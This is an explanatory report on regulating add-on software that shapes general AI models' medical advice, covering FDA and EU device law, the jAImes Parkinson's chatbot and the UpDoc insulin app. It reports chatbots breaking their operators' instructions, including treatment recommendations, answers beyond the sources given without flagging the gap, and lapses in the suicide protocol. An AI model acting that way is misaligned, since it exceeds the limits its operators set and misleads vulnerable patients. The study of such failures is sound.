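# Regulating add-on software that changes a general AI model's medical advice

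## How add-ons change medical advice and how device law sees them

A foundation model, or base model, is a general AI model that companies can adapt to many tasks and that was not made for any one medical use. Examples include the large language models behind Claude, GPT and Gemini. Health companies and clinics rarely build these models themselves. Instead, they take one from a vendor and add software, called an add-on, that changes what the combined product tells a patient or clinician. Some of these combined products are legally medical devices and some are not. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces that distinction. In the European Union, the manufacturer first decides whether its product is a device under the Medical Device Regulation, and a private inspection body then reviews riskier products.

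Legislators wrote both systems before layered products like these existed, and regulators are still working out how the systems apply to them. FDA has issued no guidance on generative AI devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper. On the accompanying page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA stresses that it is not changing policy or taking a position on whether existing law would allow the approaches the paper discusses.

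### One question, five add-ons

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a general chatbot whether they can take St John's wort for low mood. The herb weakens warfarin, so taking both makes a clot more likely. A current general model will very probably answer correctly, but it will also tend to go beyond the question, perhaps by suggesting other remedies for low mood or commenting on the warfarin dose. An add-on developer can change that answer in five ways, and most products combine several of them.

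The cheapest add-on is a set of standing instructions, text that the software places before every question the patient types. The instructions steer the model's answers without changing the model. A model instructed to give general information and never advise on treatment would now describe the interaction, leave out the alternatives and send the patient to a pharmacist.

Models usually follow such instructions, but not always. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) instructed two popular models to stay within FDA's rules for software that is not a device, and both readily produced device-like advice anyway. Those models are now old, but a newer chatbot has also failed to follow its instructions fully. jAImes is a free German chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease, built on Claude Sonnet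 4.5 and a smaller model from the French company Mistral. Its instructions forbid diagnosis, dosing and changes to therapy, and require an emergency response when a user mentions suicide. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,035 conversations from its first 129 days. In three that contained explicit suicidal thoughts, the response fell short of the protocol, and in one of those the user received no crisis contacts.

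With retrieval, the software searches a chosen set of documents for passages that match the question and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. jAImes has 221 documents, including journal articles, expert lectures and patient leaflets. The Mistral model drafts an answer from the retrieved passages, and Claude rewrites the draft in plain language. If the collection has a page on herbs and blood thinners, the warfarin patient gets the content of that page. Otherwise, the model may answer in the same tone from what it learned in its original training.

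jAImes's drug errors are examples of that second outcome. Two neurologists reread 100 conversations that an automated grader had rated "good" and found clinically critical mistakes in four. The chatbot had inappropriately recommended memantine for Parkinson's dementia and had recommended amantadine for tremor, for which it is not a first-line choice. It had also misstated how long a slow-release levodopa tablet lasts and labelled a levodopa preparation as a different drug. Lange and colleagues attributed all four mistakes to questions that went beyond the documents, which the model answered without acknowledging the gap. Two of the four were also treatment recommendations, which the product had been instructed not to make.

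Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer trains it further on examples of the desired behaviour, say several thousand drug interaction questions with answers by pharmacists, and this shifts the numerical weights inside the model. Our warfarin patient would then get something close to a pharmacist's reply without any instruction telling the model to give one. The problem is that the model also keeps its other abilities. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) examines this problem under EU device law. It argues that a maker has to define, estimate and limit the risks of a specific medical task, and that the general capabilities left in a fine-tuned model undermine this method.

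A fixed rule engine determines the medical answer instead of the language model. The model picks out "warfarin" and "St John's wort" from the patient's sentence, ordinary software looks up the pair in a table or runs a formula, and the model puts the result into words. The same inputs give the same medical answer every time. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a staff briefing for the agency's digital health advisers, uses almost the same example. It compares a simple app that looks up whether the literature reports an interaction between a herb and a drug with a generative version of the same app. FDA generally exercises enforcement discretion for the simple app, meaning that it chooses not to enforce device requirements even if the product is legally a device. The generative version could have the same stated use and still, without enough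 control, steer the patient to a different herb or drug, or invent an interaction. Steering the patient to another treatment would be a new, undeclared device function.

The last kind of add-on, an output filter, acts after the model has written its answer. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) contains a compact version, built for a Turkish medical model. Let y be the model's answer, C the retrieved evidence and τ a threshold that the developer sets. Then

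final answer = y, if Safe(y, C) ≥ τ; otherwise a revised or cautionary answer.

The function Safe scores, among other things, whether the evidence supports the answer and whether the answer contains unsupported dosage advice. If the chatbot told the warfarin patient to raise the dose to make up for the herb, the filter should catch this and substitute a warning, but that depends on how good the scoring is. The automated grader in the jAImes study, also a language model, passed all four drug errors that the neurologists found. That grader ran after the fact and blocked nothing, whereas a filter has to make the same judgement in the seconds before the patient reads the answer.

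The five kinds divide control between the company that builds the add-on and the company that makes the model in different places:

| Add-on | What the add-on developer controls | What stays with the model vendor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing instructions | The wording | The weights, and how reliably the model follows instructions |
| Retrieval | The documents, the search and the ranking | How the model uses the passages, and what it adds when they run out |
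| Fine-tuning | The extra training examples; the new weights too, if the vendor offers the model for download | The original training; the weights as well, if the vendor hosts the model |
| Fixed rule engine | The medical answer | How well the model reads the question and words the result |
| Output filter | The criteria, the threshold and the replacement text | Everything the model writes before the filter acts |

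A vendor that hosts the model decides when to retire a version, regardless of the add-on's type. A developer who downloads the weights can keep using the old version indefinitely.

### The vendor, the developer and the clinic

Three parties recur throughout this report. The model vendor makes the base model and supplies it as a hosted service or as downloadable weights. The add-on developer builds the add-on and offers the combined product. The deploying clinic, which may be a single practice or a large health system, uses the product with patients. One organisation can hold two of these roles, and sometimes a role is split between organisations. For jAImes, Anthropic and Mistral are the vendors, and a small Berlin firm, smardis.tech, wrote the software. A patient foundation, Parkinson Stiftung, commissioned it, paid for it and runs it, so the foundation has roughly the role of the deploying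 clinic.

Commentators do not agree on who should be responsible for the product. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers are lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. This is a fair argument against making clinics do the evaluation, but it applies less well to add-on developers, who may know little about the general model, the product's largest component. The law firm Hall Render, in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), notes that companies building on someone else's foundation model may lack information about its training, architecture, known limitations and updates.

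### Intended use

Device law starts with what the maker intends the product to be used for, which American law calls the intended use and European law calls the intended purpose. If it started with what software can do, every general chatbot would be a medical device, because they can all discuss a diagnosis.

In the United States a product is a device if, among other criteria, its intended use is to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Intended use means the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the labelling, which FDA may infer from what they say, how they designed the product, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, lists similar medical purposes and adds monitoring, prediction and prognosis. Its definition of intended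 purpose is narrower in one respect, because it refers only to what the maker writes in the label, instructions for use, promotional material and statements, and clinical evaluation, and not to design or circumstances of distribution. On paper, a careful European maker therefore has somewhat more power to keep a product out of the device category through its description, though a sales page that promises treatment advice would undo a cautious label.

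A general model sold for general use is therefore normally not a device. FDA staff said in 2024 that foundation models are generally not intended for a medical device use, but that a product applying one to a specific medical use may well be a device. They also outlined how generative products might be classified. Software for training clinicians or running a clinic's administration is probably not a device. A tracker that sends reminders to patients with a chronic disease may be a device for which FDA exercises enforcement discretion. Software that analyses a particular patient's case and gives that patient a diagnosis or treatment recommendation is a device that FDA intends to regulate. An add-on built to tell our patient what to take instead of St John's wort appears to belong in this last category. The rules differ when the reader is a clinician, because Congress has exempted decision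 support software for professionals that meets four criteria.

The law also attaches to the manufacturer, the party responsible for the finished product's safety and performance. Under the EU regulation, this is whoever makes a device, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name or trade mark. A company that hires programmers and markets the result under its own brand is therefore the manufacturer, rather than the programmers. American practice is similar. FDA staff applied older guidance on off-the-shelf software to foundation models by analogy. Under that guidance, a manufacturer that builds in someone else's software remains responsible for the device, even though it gives up control over that software's life cycle. The agency maintained this position in August 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by another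 law firm, the device manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device rather than the foundation model itself.

### When a disclaimer does not settle the matter

If intent decides whether device law applies, a maker might hope to avoid it by stating that its product is "for information only, not medical advice". *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that makers of general models already warn against using them for clinical decisions, but that the public increasingly uses them for health decisions.

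The clearest American evidence that a disclaimer can fail comes from a fitness wristband with no chatbot. WHOOP sells a wristband with a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning. The company called this a wellness feature and attached disclaimers. FDA rejected that description in a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). It reasoned that a blood pressure estimate is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, however the product is labeled. It also cited the green, yellow and orange gauge that displayed the reading, and the company's own references to "medical-grade" insights. FDA found that the disclaimers did not outweigh this evidence, and it took people's use of the feature to monitor their hypertension as proof that the disclaimers did not work.

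The case ended better for WHOOP after FDA loosened its policy on wellness products in January 2026 and the company changed both the feature and its labelling. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reprints the closing letter, in which FDA wrote that it does not intend to enforce device requirements for the product "as modified". FDA was again exercising enforcement discretion. It did not concede that the original feature had never been a device, and it limited the letter to this one product. The reasoning about disclaimers therefore still stands, but the case also shows that where FDA draws the line can change with its policy. How far the case applies to chatbots is less certain, since a number on a coloured gauge has a clearer medical meaning than a paragraph of text.

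The closest thing to evidence on text comes from the UK. In February 2026 the country's device regulator, the MHRA, gathered people from industry, the health service and universities to discuss products built on language models. The MHRA's report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, records their opinions and is not policy. The delegates thought that whether a product counts as a device should depend on what it actually does and the risk it poses, and that a stated intent or a simple disclaimer was not enough. They also thought phrasing mattered: "You have this disease" sounded to them like a device and "You may have this disease" did not. This second view is hard to reconcile with the first, because one line of standing instructions can make a model hedge every sentence. A product's legal status would then depend on a line that is easy to write and that the model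 may not always follow.

jAImes shows a purpose statement doing its job, so far. An outside legal assessment concluded that the chatbot is not a device under EU law because its purpose is confined to general information about the disease. No regulator or court has tested that conclusion, as far as the published study shows. Nearly half of the conversations touched on medication, and some of the answers went past the stated purpose, as the memantine case did. Under the European definition those answers count for little unless the foundation advertises them. In the United States FDA could point to them, much as it pointed to WHOOP's users.

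### Classes and routes to market

Most add-ons that count as devices are "software as a medical device", which means software that has a medical purpose and achieves it without being part of a hardware device. The term covers a phone app that advises on insulin but not the code inside an insulin pump. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their rules, set out the definition in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2013), and FDA still uses it. European guidance uses the term "medical device software" instead. Sobande (2025), a consultant who reviewed the latest revision of that guidance, notes that a maker of modular software must now define an intended purpose for each module as well as for the whole device.

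FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Class I products must meet general requirements such as registration and the reporting of adverse events, but most need no review before sale. For the rest there are three main routes:

- 510(k) clearance, for a device of low to moderate risk that resembles one already legally on the market. The maker has to show "substantial equivalence" in intended use, technology and performance.
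- De Novo classification, for a device of low to moderate risk with no such predecessor.
- Premarket approval, for high-risk devices, which requires clinical evidence.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, most of them through 510(k). The Service found no generative AI devices among them. This matters because a new kind of product with no comparable predecessor cannot use 510(k), so its maker has to start with De Novo or a more demanding route.

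The EU sorts medical devices into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, by intended purpose and risk, according to the Luxembourg government's page *Medical devices*. No European agency has FDA's role. The manufacturer assesses its own product against the regulation and affixes the CE mark to declare that it conforms. For most Class I products, that is the whole procedure. Above Class I, a notified body, which is a private organisation designated by a member state, must examine the product or the manufacturer's quality system before the manufacturer can affix the mark. Buyers can tell that a notified body took part by the four-digit number beside the CE mark, according to a glossary from the Austrian health institute Gesundheit Österreich (2023). Software seldom stays in Class I, because a provision called Rule 11 puts most programs that inform diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher.

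### Three questions for every case

Device law raises three questions about an add-on: whether the product is a device, who its manufacturer is, and what happens when part of it changes. The last is the hardest for add-ons because the developer can't always keep the underlying model from changing, even if it freezes its own instructions, documents and rules. As the Congressional Research Service explains, FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. If the maker changes the device, FDA generally requires a new submission unless it approved a plan for that change in advance.

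jAImes has an answer to each. It is not a device, on the outside lawyers' reading of its purpose. If it became one, say by adding symptom tracking, the manufacturer would probably be the foundation, which had it made and offers it to the public, and not the firm that wrote the code. And its parts have already changed. The operators kept the instructions, documents and model versions fixed for the 129 days of the study, then replaced the Mistral model and part of the search system at the first maintenance in March 2026. They needed no regulator's permission for that. Because vendors retire old models, nobody can now reproduce exactly the answers that the first users received.

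## UpDoc: an insulin add-on that keeps dosing away from the language model

jAImes stays outside device law, on its lawyers' reading, because its purpose is to give general information. UpDoc had no such option. It is an American smartphone app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to inject, and patients can speak or type to it in ordinary language. Software that gives a particular patient a dose is a device, so the company behind the app, UpDoc, Inc., applied to FDA for 510(k) clearance. FDA received the application, numbered K253281, on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app on 23 December, 85 days later. The company did not publicise this until June 2026, when it announced the first cleared software device to use large language models with patients.

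A wrong insulin dose can put someone in hospital within hours, and general models may not be safe enough to calculate doses. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reported research by the company Doximity that found many dosing errors in such models. These findings call for some caution because Doximity's own dose-checking tool did better in the same research. UpDoc's design does not depend on whether general models dose accurately, since the language model holds the conversation and ordinary software calculates the dose.

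### From the clinician's plan to the dose

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the fullest official account of UpDoc, describes a web portal for clinicians, a mobile app for patients, and a cloud application that contains a Conversation Service (the "UpDoc Agent") and a Clinical Service.

A clinician first enters the patient's plan in the portal. The plan covers the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what to do about symptoms and high or low readings. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, by typing or talking to the app. A glucose meter or continuous monitor can also send readings over Bluetooth. The cloud application applies the plan to these data and returns an instruction. FDA does not specify which service does what, but the names suggest that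 the Conversation Service collects the data and the Clinical Service does the arithmetic.

UpDoc's own summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, gives the limits on that arithmetic. A dose can change by no more than 20% at a time unless the clinician sets a different limit. It can increase every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and decrease daily. Several decreases in a row trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom the plan does not cover, the system locks and the app tells the patient to seek medical attention.

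UpDoc, Inc. is both the add-on developer and the manufacturer. The clinics that deploy the device have more control than device buyers usually have, because their clinicians choose the rule that sets the dose. FDA's documents do not name a model vendor.

### A misheard glucose reading

A small example shows what this design protects against. The rule below is an illustration, much simpler than a real plan, and is not UpDoc's. It uses the patient's last three fasting glucose readings, in milligrams per decilitre:

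- If any reading is below 70, cut the dose by 10% and tell the patient to eat something sweet.
- Otherwise, if the average is above 130, raise the dose by 2 units.
- Otherwise, leave the dose alone.
- Never change the dose by more than 20% at once.

Suppose a patient takes 20 units a day and has readings of 126, 128 and, this morning, 60. Because the last reading is too low, the rule cuts the dose to 18 units and the app tells the patient to eat something sweet.

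If the patient says "sixty" but the Conversation Service records 160, no reading is below 70 and the average is (126 + 128 + 160) / 3 = 138. The rule therefore raises the dose to 22 units and gives no advice to eat, even though the patient's blood glucose is already too low.

The fixed logic worked correctly here, and it prevents several other errors. The language model cannot invent a dose of 40 units, because its text does not enter the calculation. A patient cannot talk the system into a higher dose, as might happen with an open chatbot. The 20% limit also keeps any single mistaken dose between 16 and 24 units, but 22 is within that range, so the rule would not flag it.

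Symptoms raise a similar difficulty. UpDoc told FDA that the app "does not interpret or diagnose symptoms" and only lets patients log whether they have them. That is plausible if patients tick a box, but if a patient says "I went a bit wobbly after breakfast", some part of the software has to decide whether this counts as a symptom of low glucose. If it wrongly decides that it doesn't, the lock that should stop a dose increase won't engage. The model could also state the wrong number if it is used to put the calculated dose into words, although patients could check the dose against the app's record of their current insulin instructions.

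A connected glucose meter guards against such errors by bypassing the conversation, and an app that reads each number back for confirmation would catch many of them. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a device consultancy, sketches how UpDoc probably works and includes both confirmations and data checks. FDA's published documents describe neither. The consultancy sees the main risk in the same place as the example above: "Will the model extract and route the right facts?"

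### The comparison with d-Nav

A 510(k) applicant has to name a predicate, the earlier device to which it claims equivalence. UpDoc chose Hygieia's d-Nav System, an insulin dose calculator that FDA had cleared under the number K181916. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database gives the clearance date as 4 February 2019. Both products calculate the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes, require a prescription, and use starting instructions set by a clinician.

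UpDoc's summary for FDA lists differences from d-Nav that mostly concern data entry and safety. d-Nav patients type their readings on a keypad or transfer them from a meter, while UpDoc adds voice and chat. Unlike d-Nav, UpDoc also takes symptoms into account. Some of UpDoc's dosing limits are looser. d-Nav raises a dose no more than once a week, and its limit of 20% (30% for increases on some plans) is built into the device, whereas UpDoc's is a default that a clinician can change.

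FDA put both products in Class II under the code NDC, "calculator, drug dose". The regulation behind that code is titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator" because it originally covered lung function. Innolitics notes that the regulation is sparse and lacks the detailed special controls that FDA often writes for newer types of device. The classification therefore imposed no requirements specific to language models on UpDoc.

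Under "Clinical Studies", FDA's decision summary has the words "Not applicable". The company wrote in its own summary, "No clinical testing was performed." FDA gives no reason, but it may be that a 510(k) applicant need not show again that devices of this kind help patients. If the intended use is the same as an earlier device's and the dose calculation is similar, the remaining questions are whether the new software works and whether people can use it safely.

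FDA relied on two kinds of evidence. The first was documentation at the level for software of "major" concern, which included design specifications, a risk analysis, cybersecurity measures and tests across anticipated uses. The second was usability studies with clinicians and with adult patients with varying experience of technology and of managing diabetes. FDA concluded that users could operate the app without errors that would compromise safety or treatment. The published summary does not give the number of participants or the error rate for readings entered by voice.

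d-Nav did have a clinical trial of its own. As Healio's *Insulin dosing system associated with 1% HbA1c reduction in type 2 diabetes* (2019) reported, patients who used it for six months lowered their HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over several weeks, by 1 percentage point. That was 0.7 points better than patients who had support from health professionals instead. But d-Nav was more than a calculator. According to Muoio, in *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance*, the service also used a small team of in-house health professionals, and the trial had 181 patients. Its result supports frequent dose adjustment by a fixed method. It is much weaker evidence for an app that collects the numbers by conversation.

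Whether d-Nav was a good enough comparison depends on whether conversation raises a new safety question. UpDoc argued that its product raises no new issues of safety or effectiveness, and FDA agreed that the two devices are substantially equivalent. The argument has some merit, since a patient using a keypad can also enter 160 instead of 60. But the patient can see a typing error on the screen while making it. A language model can also fill in a reading that the patient never gave, and its pattern of errors may change when the vendor replaces it. The decision looks defensible for such a narrow product, but a published error rate for spoken readings would make it much easier to defend.

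### The Stanford trial

UpDoc's founders tested the general idea before starting the company. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 32 adults from four Stanford primary care clinics. All had type 2 diabetes and needed to start or adjust a once-daily, long-acting insulin.

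Half of them received an Amazon smart speaker with a purpose-built assistant. Each patient's clinician chose a dosing protocol in a web portal. Every day, the patient started a conversation with a set phrase, reported their fasting glucose and recent insulin, and heard the updated dose. This took about two minutes. For the other half, clinicians adjusted the insulin as usual. These patients also got a speaker, but it only reminded them to fill in an online log. Each patient took part for eight weeks.

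| Outcome | Voice assistant (16 patients) | Usual care (16 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median time to reach the glucose goal | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients with glucose under control at eight weeks | 13 | 4 |
| Insulin adherence, from patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of non-severe low glucose | 11 | 10 |

These are large differences, and neither group had an episode of severe low glucose. But the trial was tiny, and average fasting glucose in the usual-care group rose by 23 milligrams per decilitre, which may have made the assistant look more effective than it was. Nayak and colleagues also acknowledge that some patients in that group may have taken their insulin without logging it. They credit the benefit mainly to frequent adjustments and to patients following the protocol. Because they did not compare the assistant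 with a similar app without speech, the trial can't show how much the voice interface contributed.

The trial also did not test a language model. The assistant ran on Alexa, Amazon's voice platform, and followed fixed rules even in the conversation. The team finished building and testing it in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. It handled one daily insulin, while UpDoc supports 14 insulin products and plans with several injections a day. The safety figures also would not show the error in the example above, because patients reported most of the data. If the smart speaker recorded a low reading as a high one, it would not have counted as an episode of low glucose.

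Some coverage of the clearance has blurred this difference. For example, Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) credits "the technology" with the trial's results. The trial is part of UpDoc's history, but the evidence FDA described when it cleared the app did not include it.

### Did FDA clear a language model?

UpDoc (2026) said in its June announcement that the app was the first FDA-cleared software as a medical device with patient-facing large language models. FDA's decision summary does not contain the term "language model". Fifteen days before the announcement, the Congressional Research Service published its report that found no generative AI devices among FDA's authorisations.

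The Service's statement is weaker evidence against UpDoc than it seems, because anyone who read FDA's summary at the time would have seen a dose calculator with a "Conversation Service" and no reason to count it as generative AI. The Service did mention a patient-facing generative AI product from another company, RecovryAI. FDA had given that product breakthrough designation in March 2026, which offers closer contact with FDA and priority review but does not allow the company to sell it.

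On the day of the announcement, Innolitics was not sure that UpDoc meant the December clearance, because UpDoc might have obtained a newer one that had not yet reached the public database. Two law firm publications, McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, connect the announcement to the December decision, which is the more natural reading.

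Public evidence about UpDoc's language model is indirect. The consultancy Innolitics cites trade press reports from 2024 that UpDoc used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. It also found a March 2025 patent that describes a language model that collects glucose and medication data in conversation and a separate clinical algorithm that sets the dose. Innolitics notes that a patent does not prove how the cleared product works. FDA's public documents do not identify any model, version or settings, though the confidential application may well include them.

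FDA most likely cleared a dose calculator whose conversational part uses language models, and treated that part as a way to enter data and receive instructions. If so, UpDoc's claim is compatible with the wording of FDA's summary. But "first" is the company's own description. FDA's list of AI devices has had no label for language models, so another conversational product could already be on it unnoticed. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026), the agency intends to explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models.

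The announcement also describes a broader product than the one in FDA's documents. UpDoc says its platform can adjust medications, facilitate lab orders and coordinate with care teams, but the December clearance covers insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes. Some of the other functions may be administrative work that needs no clearance, but treating another disease would not fall into that category. Because promotional claims count towards intended use, UpDoc has a legal reason to keep its claims close to what FDA cleared.

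Law firms disagree about how long the separation between talking and deciding will last. Steptoe expects later companies to let the model decide a little more with each new product. McGuireWoods expects clinical AI to remain a support tool, partly because state laws restrict who may practise medicine. UpDoc is already working on something more ambitious. In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead development of an "autonomous clinical AI system". Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA have joined the initiative.

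### Replacing the language model

Along with the app, the FDA authorised a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes that UpDoc can make without a new application if it follows the agreed tests. The decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five. UpDoc's summary also lists five, so "six" is probably an error.

| Category | Examples | Does a new language model fit? |
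| --- | --- | --- |
| Default values and clinical definitions | Target glucose range, number of readings in an average, maximum configurable dose, symptom definitions | No |
| Insulin product references | New insulins and biosimilars, updated dosing ranges | No |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, sliding scales | No |
| User interface | Spanish or Mandarin, portal layout, colours and icons | Probably not, though a new language may depend on what the model can do |
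| Ways to enter data | Apple HealthKit, new glucose monitors, voice commands | The closest match, but a new model behind the existing voice feature is not a new way to enter data |

FDA attached conditions to all of these. UpDoc's automated tests must all pass, and readings from a new source must exactly match manually entered values. Every change must also keep the insulin dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose, and must leave core clinical decision-making unchanged. The third category fits these conditions a little awkwardly, since carbohydrate counting seems to need new dosing logic. UpDoc's summary describes that category more narrowly, as additional workflow options "within the cleared dosing logic".

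On the published wording, replacing the language model most likely falls outside UpDoc's plan, even if the dosing logic stays the same. Keeping that logic unchanged is a condition on the listed changes, and meeting it does not authorise others. UpDoc's description of the plan is also stricter than FDA's about the two categories that come closest to covering a replacement. Interface changes must not alter safety-critical task flows, and new input methods must not change data quality. Reporting a glucose reading is surely safety-critical, and a model that misrecognises speech more often would lower data quality.

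Under the clearance letter, UpDoc needs a new 510(k) if a change outside the plan could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so a new model does not automatically require one. The company has to make that assessment first. It could reasonably argue that a new model changes nothing important if it records readings and symptoms at least as accurately as the old one. To support this, it would need results from tests of the conversation, since tests of the dosing logic would pass whatever the model did.

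UpDoc may not be able to postpone the question. GPT-4, one of the models named in the 2024 reports, dates from 2023, which is old for a hosted model. FDA's public documents do not show which model the app used in December 2025, so outsiders cannot tell whether UpDoc has since replaced GPT-4.

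## FDA's 2026 decision support guidance: which add-ons are not devices

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, some software that advises health care professionals is not legally a device. UpDoc could not use this exemption because it gives insulin instructions to patients. If a doctor, rather than a patient, asks an add-on whether St John's wort is safe with warfarin, the add-on may need no clearance, even if it gives the same answer.

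Software falls outside the Act's definition of a device only if it meets all four of the Act's criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets them. FDA issued this guidance on 6 January to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. The consultancy Innolitics transcribed the reissued text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The guidance is not binding, and a court could interpret the Act differently.

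The guidance also covers decision support software in general, not language models specifically. FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote innovation in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that it is hardly about AI. The text mentions AI techniques only in passing, as one of several methods that a maker might describe to users. Developers of add-ons therefore have to apply general rules to a technology that FDA did not discuss.

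### The four criteria

Under the first criterion, the software must not be intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as ECG leads. FDA counts even an ordinary photograph as a medical image when software analyses it for a medical purpose, so an add-on that sends a patient's phone picture of a rash to the model fails this criterion. A "pattern" means repeated measurements, such as readings from a continuous glucose monitor. A single laboratory glucose result is not a pattern, and FDA added in 2026 that vital signs taken at separate visits generally are not either. FDA admits that there is a continuum between these cases. Its examples allow software to use a patient's average daily step count but not five consecutive intervals between heartbeats.

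Under the second criterion, the software must be intended to display, analyse or print medical information. This can be patient information, such as symptoms and test results, or general information, such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. FDA expects other general sources to be similarly reliable, meaning that they are independently verified and omit nothing material. A general model fits this description poorly because it learned much of its medical knowledge from unverified text. Retrieval helps because the developer chooses the documents, but jAImes, the German Parkinson's chatbot, answered from its original training when its documents did not cover a question. FDA does not address whether knowledge stored in a model's weights counts as information that the software analyses.

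The third criterion requires software to support or provide recommendations to health care professionals, including nurses and other licensed staff as well as doctors. FDA accepts lists of treatment options, ranked lists, drug interaction warnings, reminders and summaries of patient records. Software fails this criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, or if its maker intends it to replace or direct the professional's judgement.

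Finally, the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. FDA recommends that the maker identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. FDA also recommends that the output for each patient include relevant facts and gaps, such as a missing test result. Makers may use another approach that achieves the same result. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion regardless of what it displays, because FDA considers the professional unlikely to have time for the review.

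### What FDA changed, and what it only stopped enforcing

Under the 2022 guidance, a tool that gave doctors one recommendation instead of a list was a device. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics objected that this forced developers to invent alternatives when clinical guidelines supported a single best option. Under the 2026 guidance, a tool that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion, but FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against it if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the tool meets the other three criteria.

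This is enforcement discretion, which gives a developer less protection than the exclusion does. Congress removed software that meets all four criteria from the definition of a device, and FDA cannot reverse that by changing its policy. The single-answer tool, however, is still legally a device. Gonzalez and Newberger note that developers get the same outcome for now, but that FDA can withdraw its discretion. It could do so quickly, since it made the January 2026 changes without seeking public comment. FDA's position has also shifted considerably since January 2025, when, the National Law Review reports, it staunchly defended some of the stricter positions in denying a citizen petition. A company planning a product for the next ten years would be unwise to treat the two protections as equivalent.

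Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) observes that FDA leaves open how developers should judge whether only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. FDA's examples suggest a loose reading of this condition. One is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Doctors often have several reasonable antibiotics to choose from, so if this example qualifies, the condition can't literally require that there be only one appropriate option.

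The condition is especially hard to apply to a language model, which can give one confident answer whether or not there are others. A developer would need to know that the alternatives are improbable, and models may be weak at judging this. Mass General Brigham's *AI Chatbot Lacks Clinical Reasoning* describes a test of 21 general models on 29 published cases. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis, but each failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses. The study used models available when it was submitted, and newer ones may do better. Still, a tool that finds the most likely answer more reliably than it finds the alternatives is poorly suited to judging when only one answer is acceptable.

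FDA also softened its position on risk scores. In 2022 it treated a score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which made the software a device. It now extends its discretion to software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The discretion does not cover the software if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, or if it uses genetic data with no established relevance. In another example, on risk after a lung transplant, FDA allows predictions for 90 days and one year. Gonzalez and Newberger complain that FDA does not say where the cutoff falls between 24 hours and 90 days.

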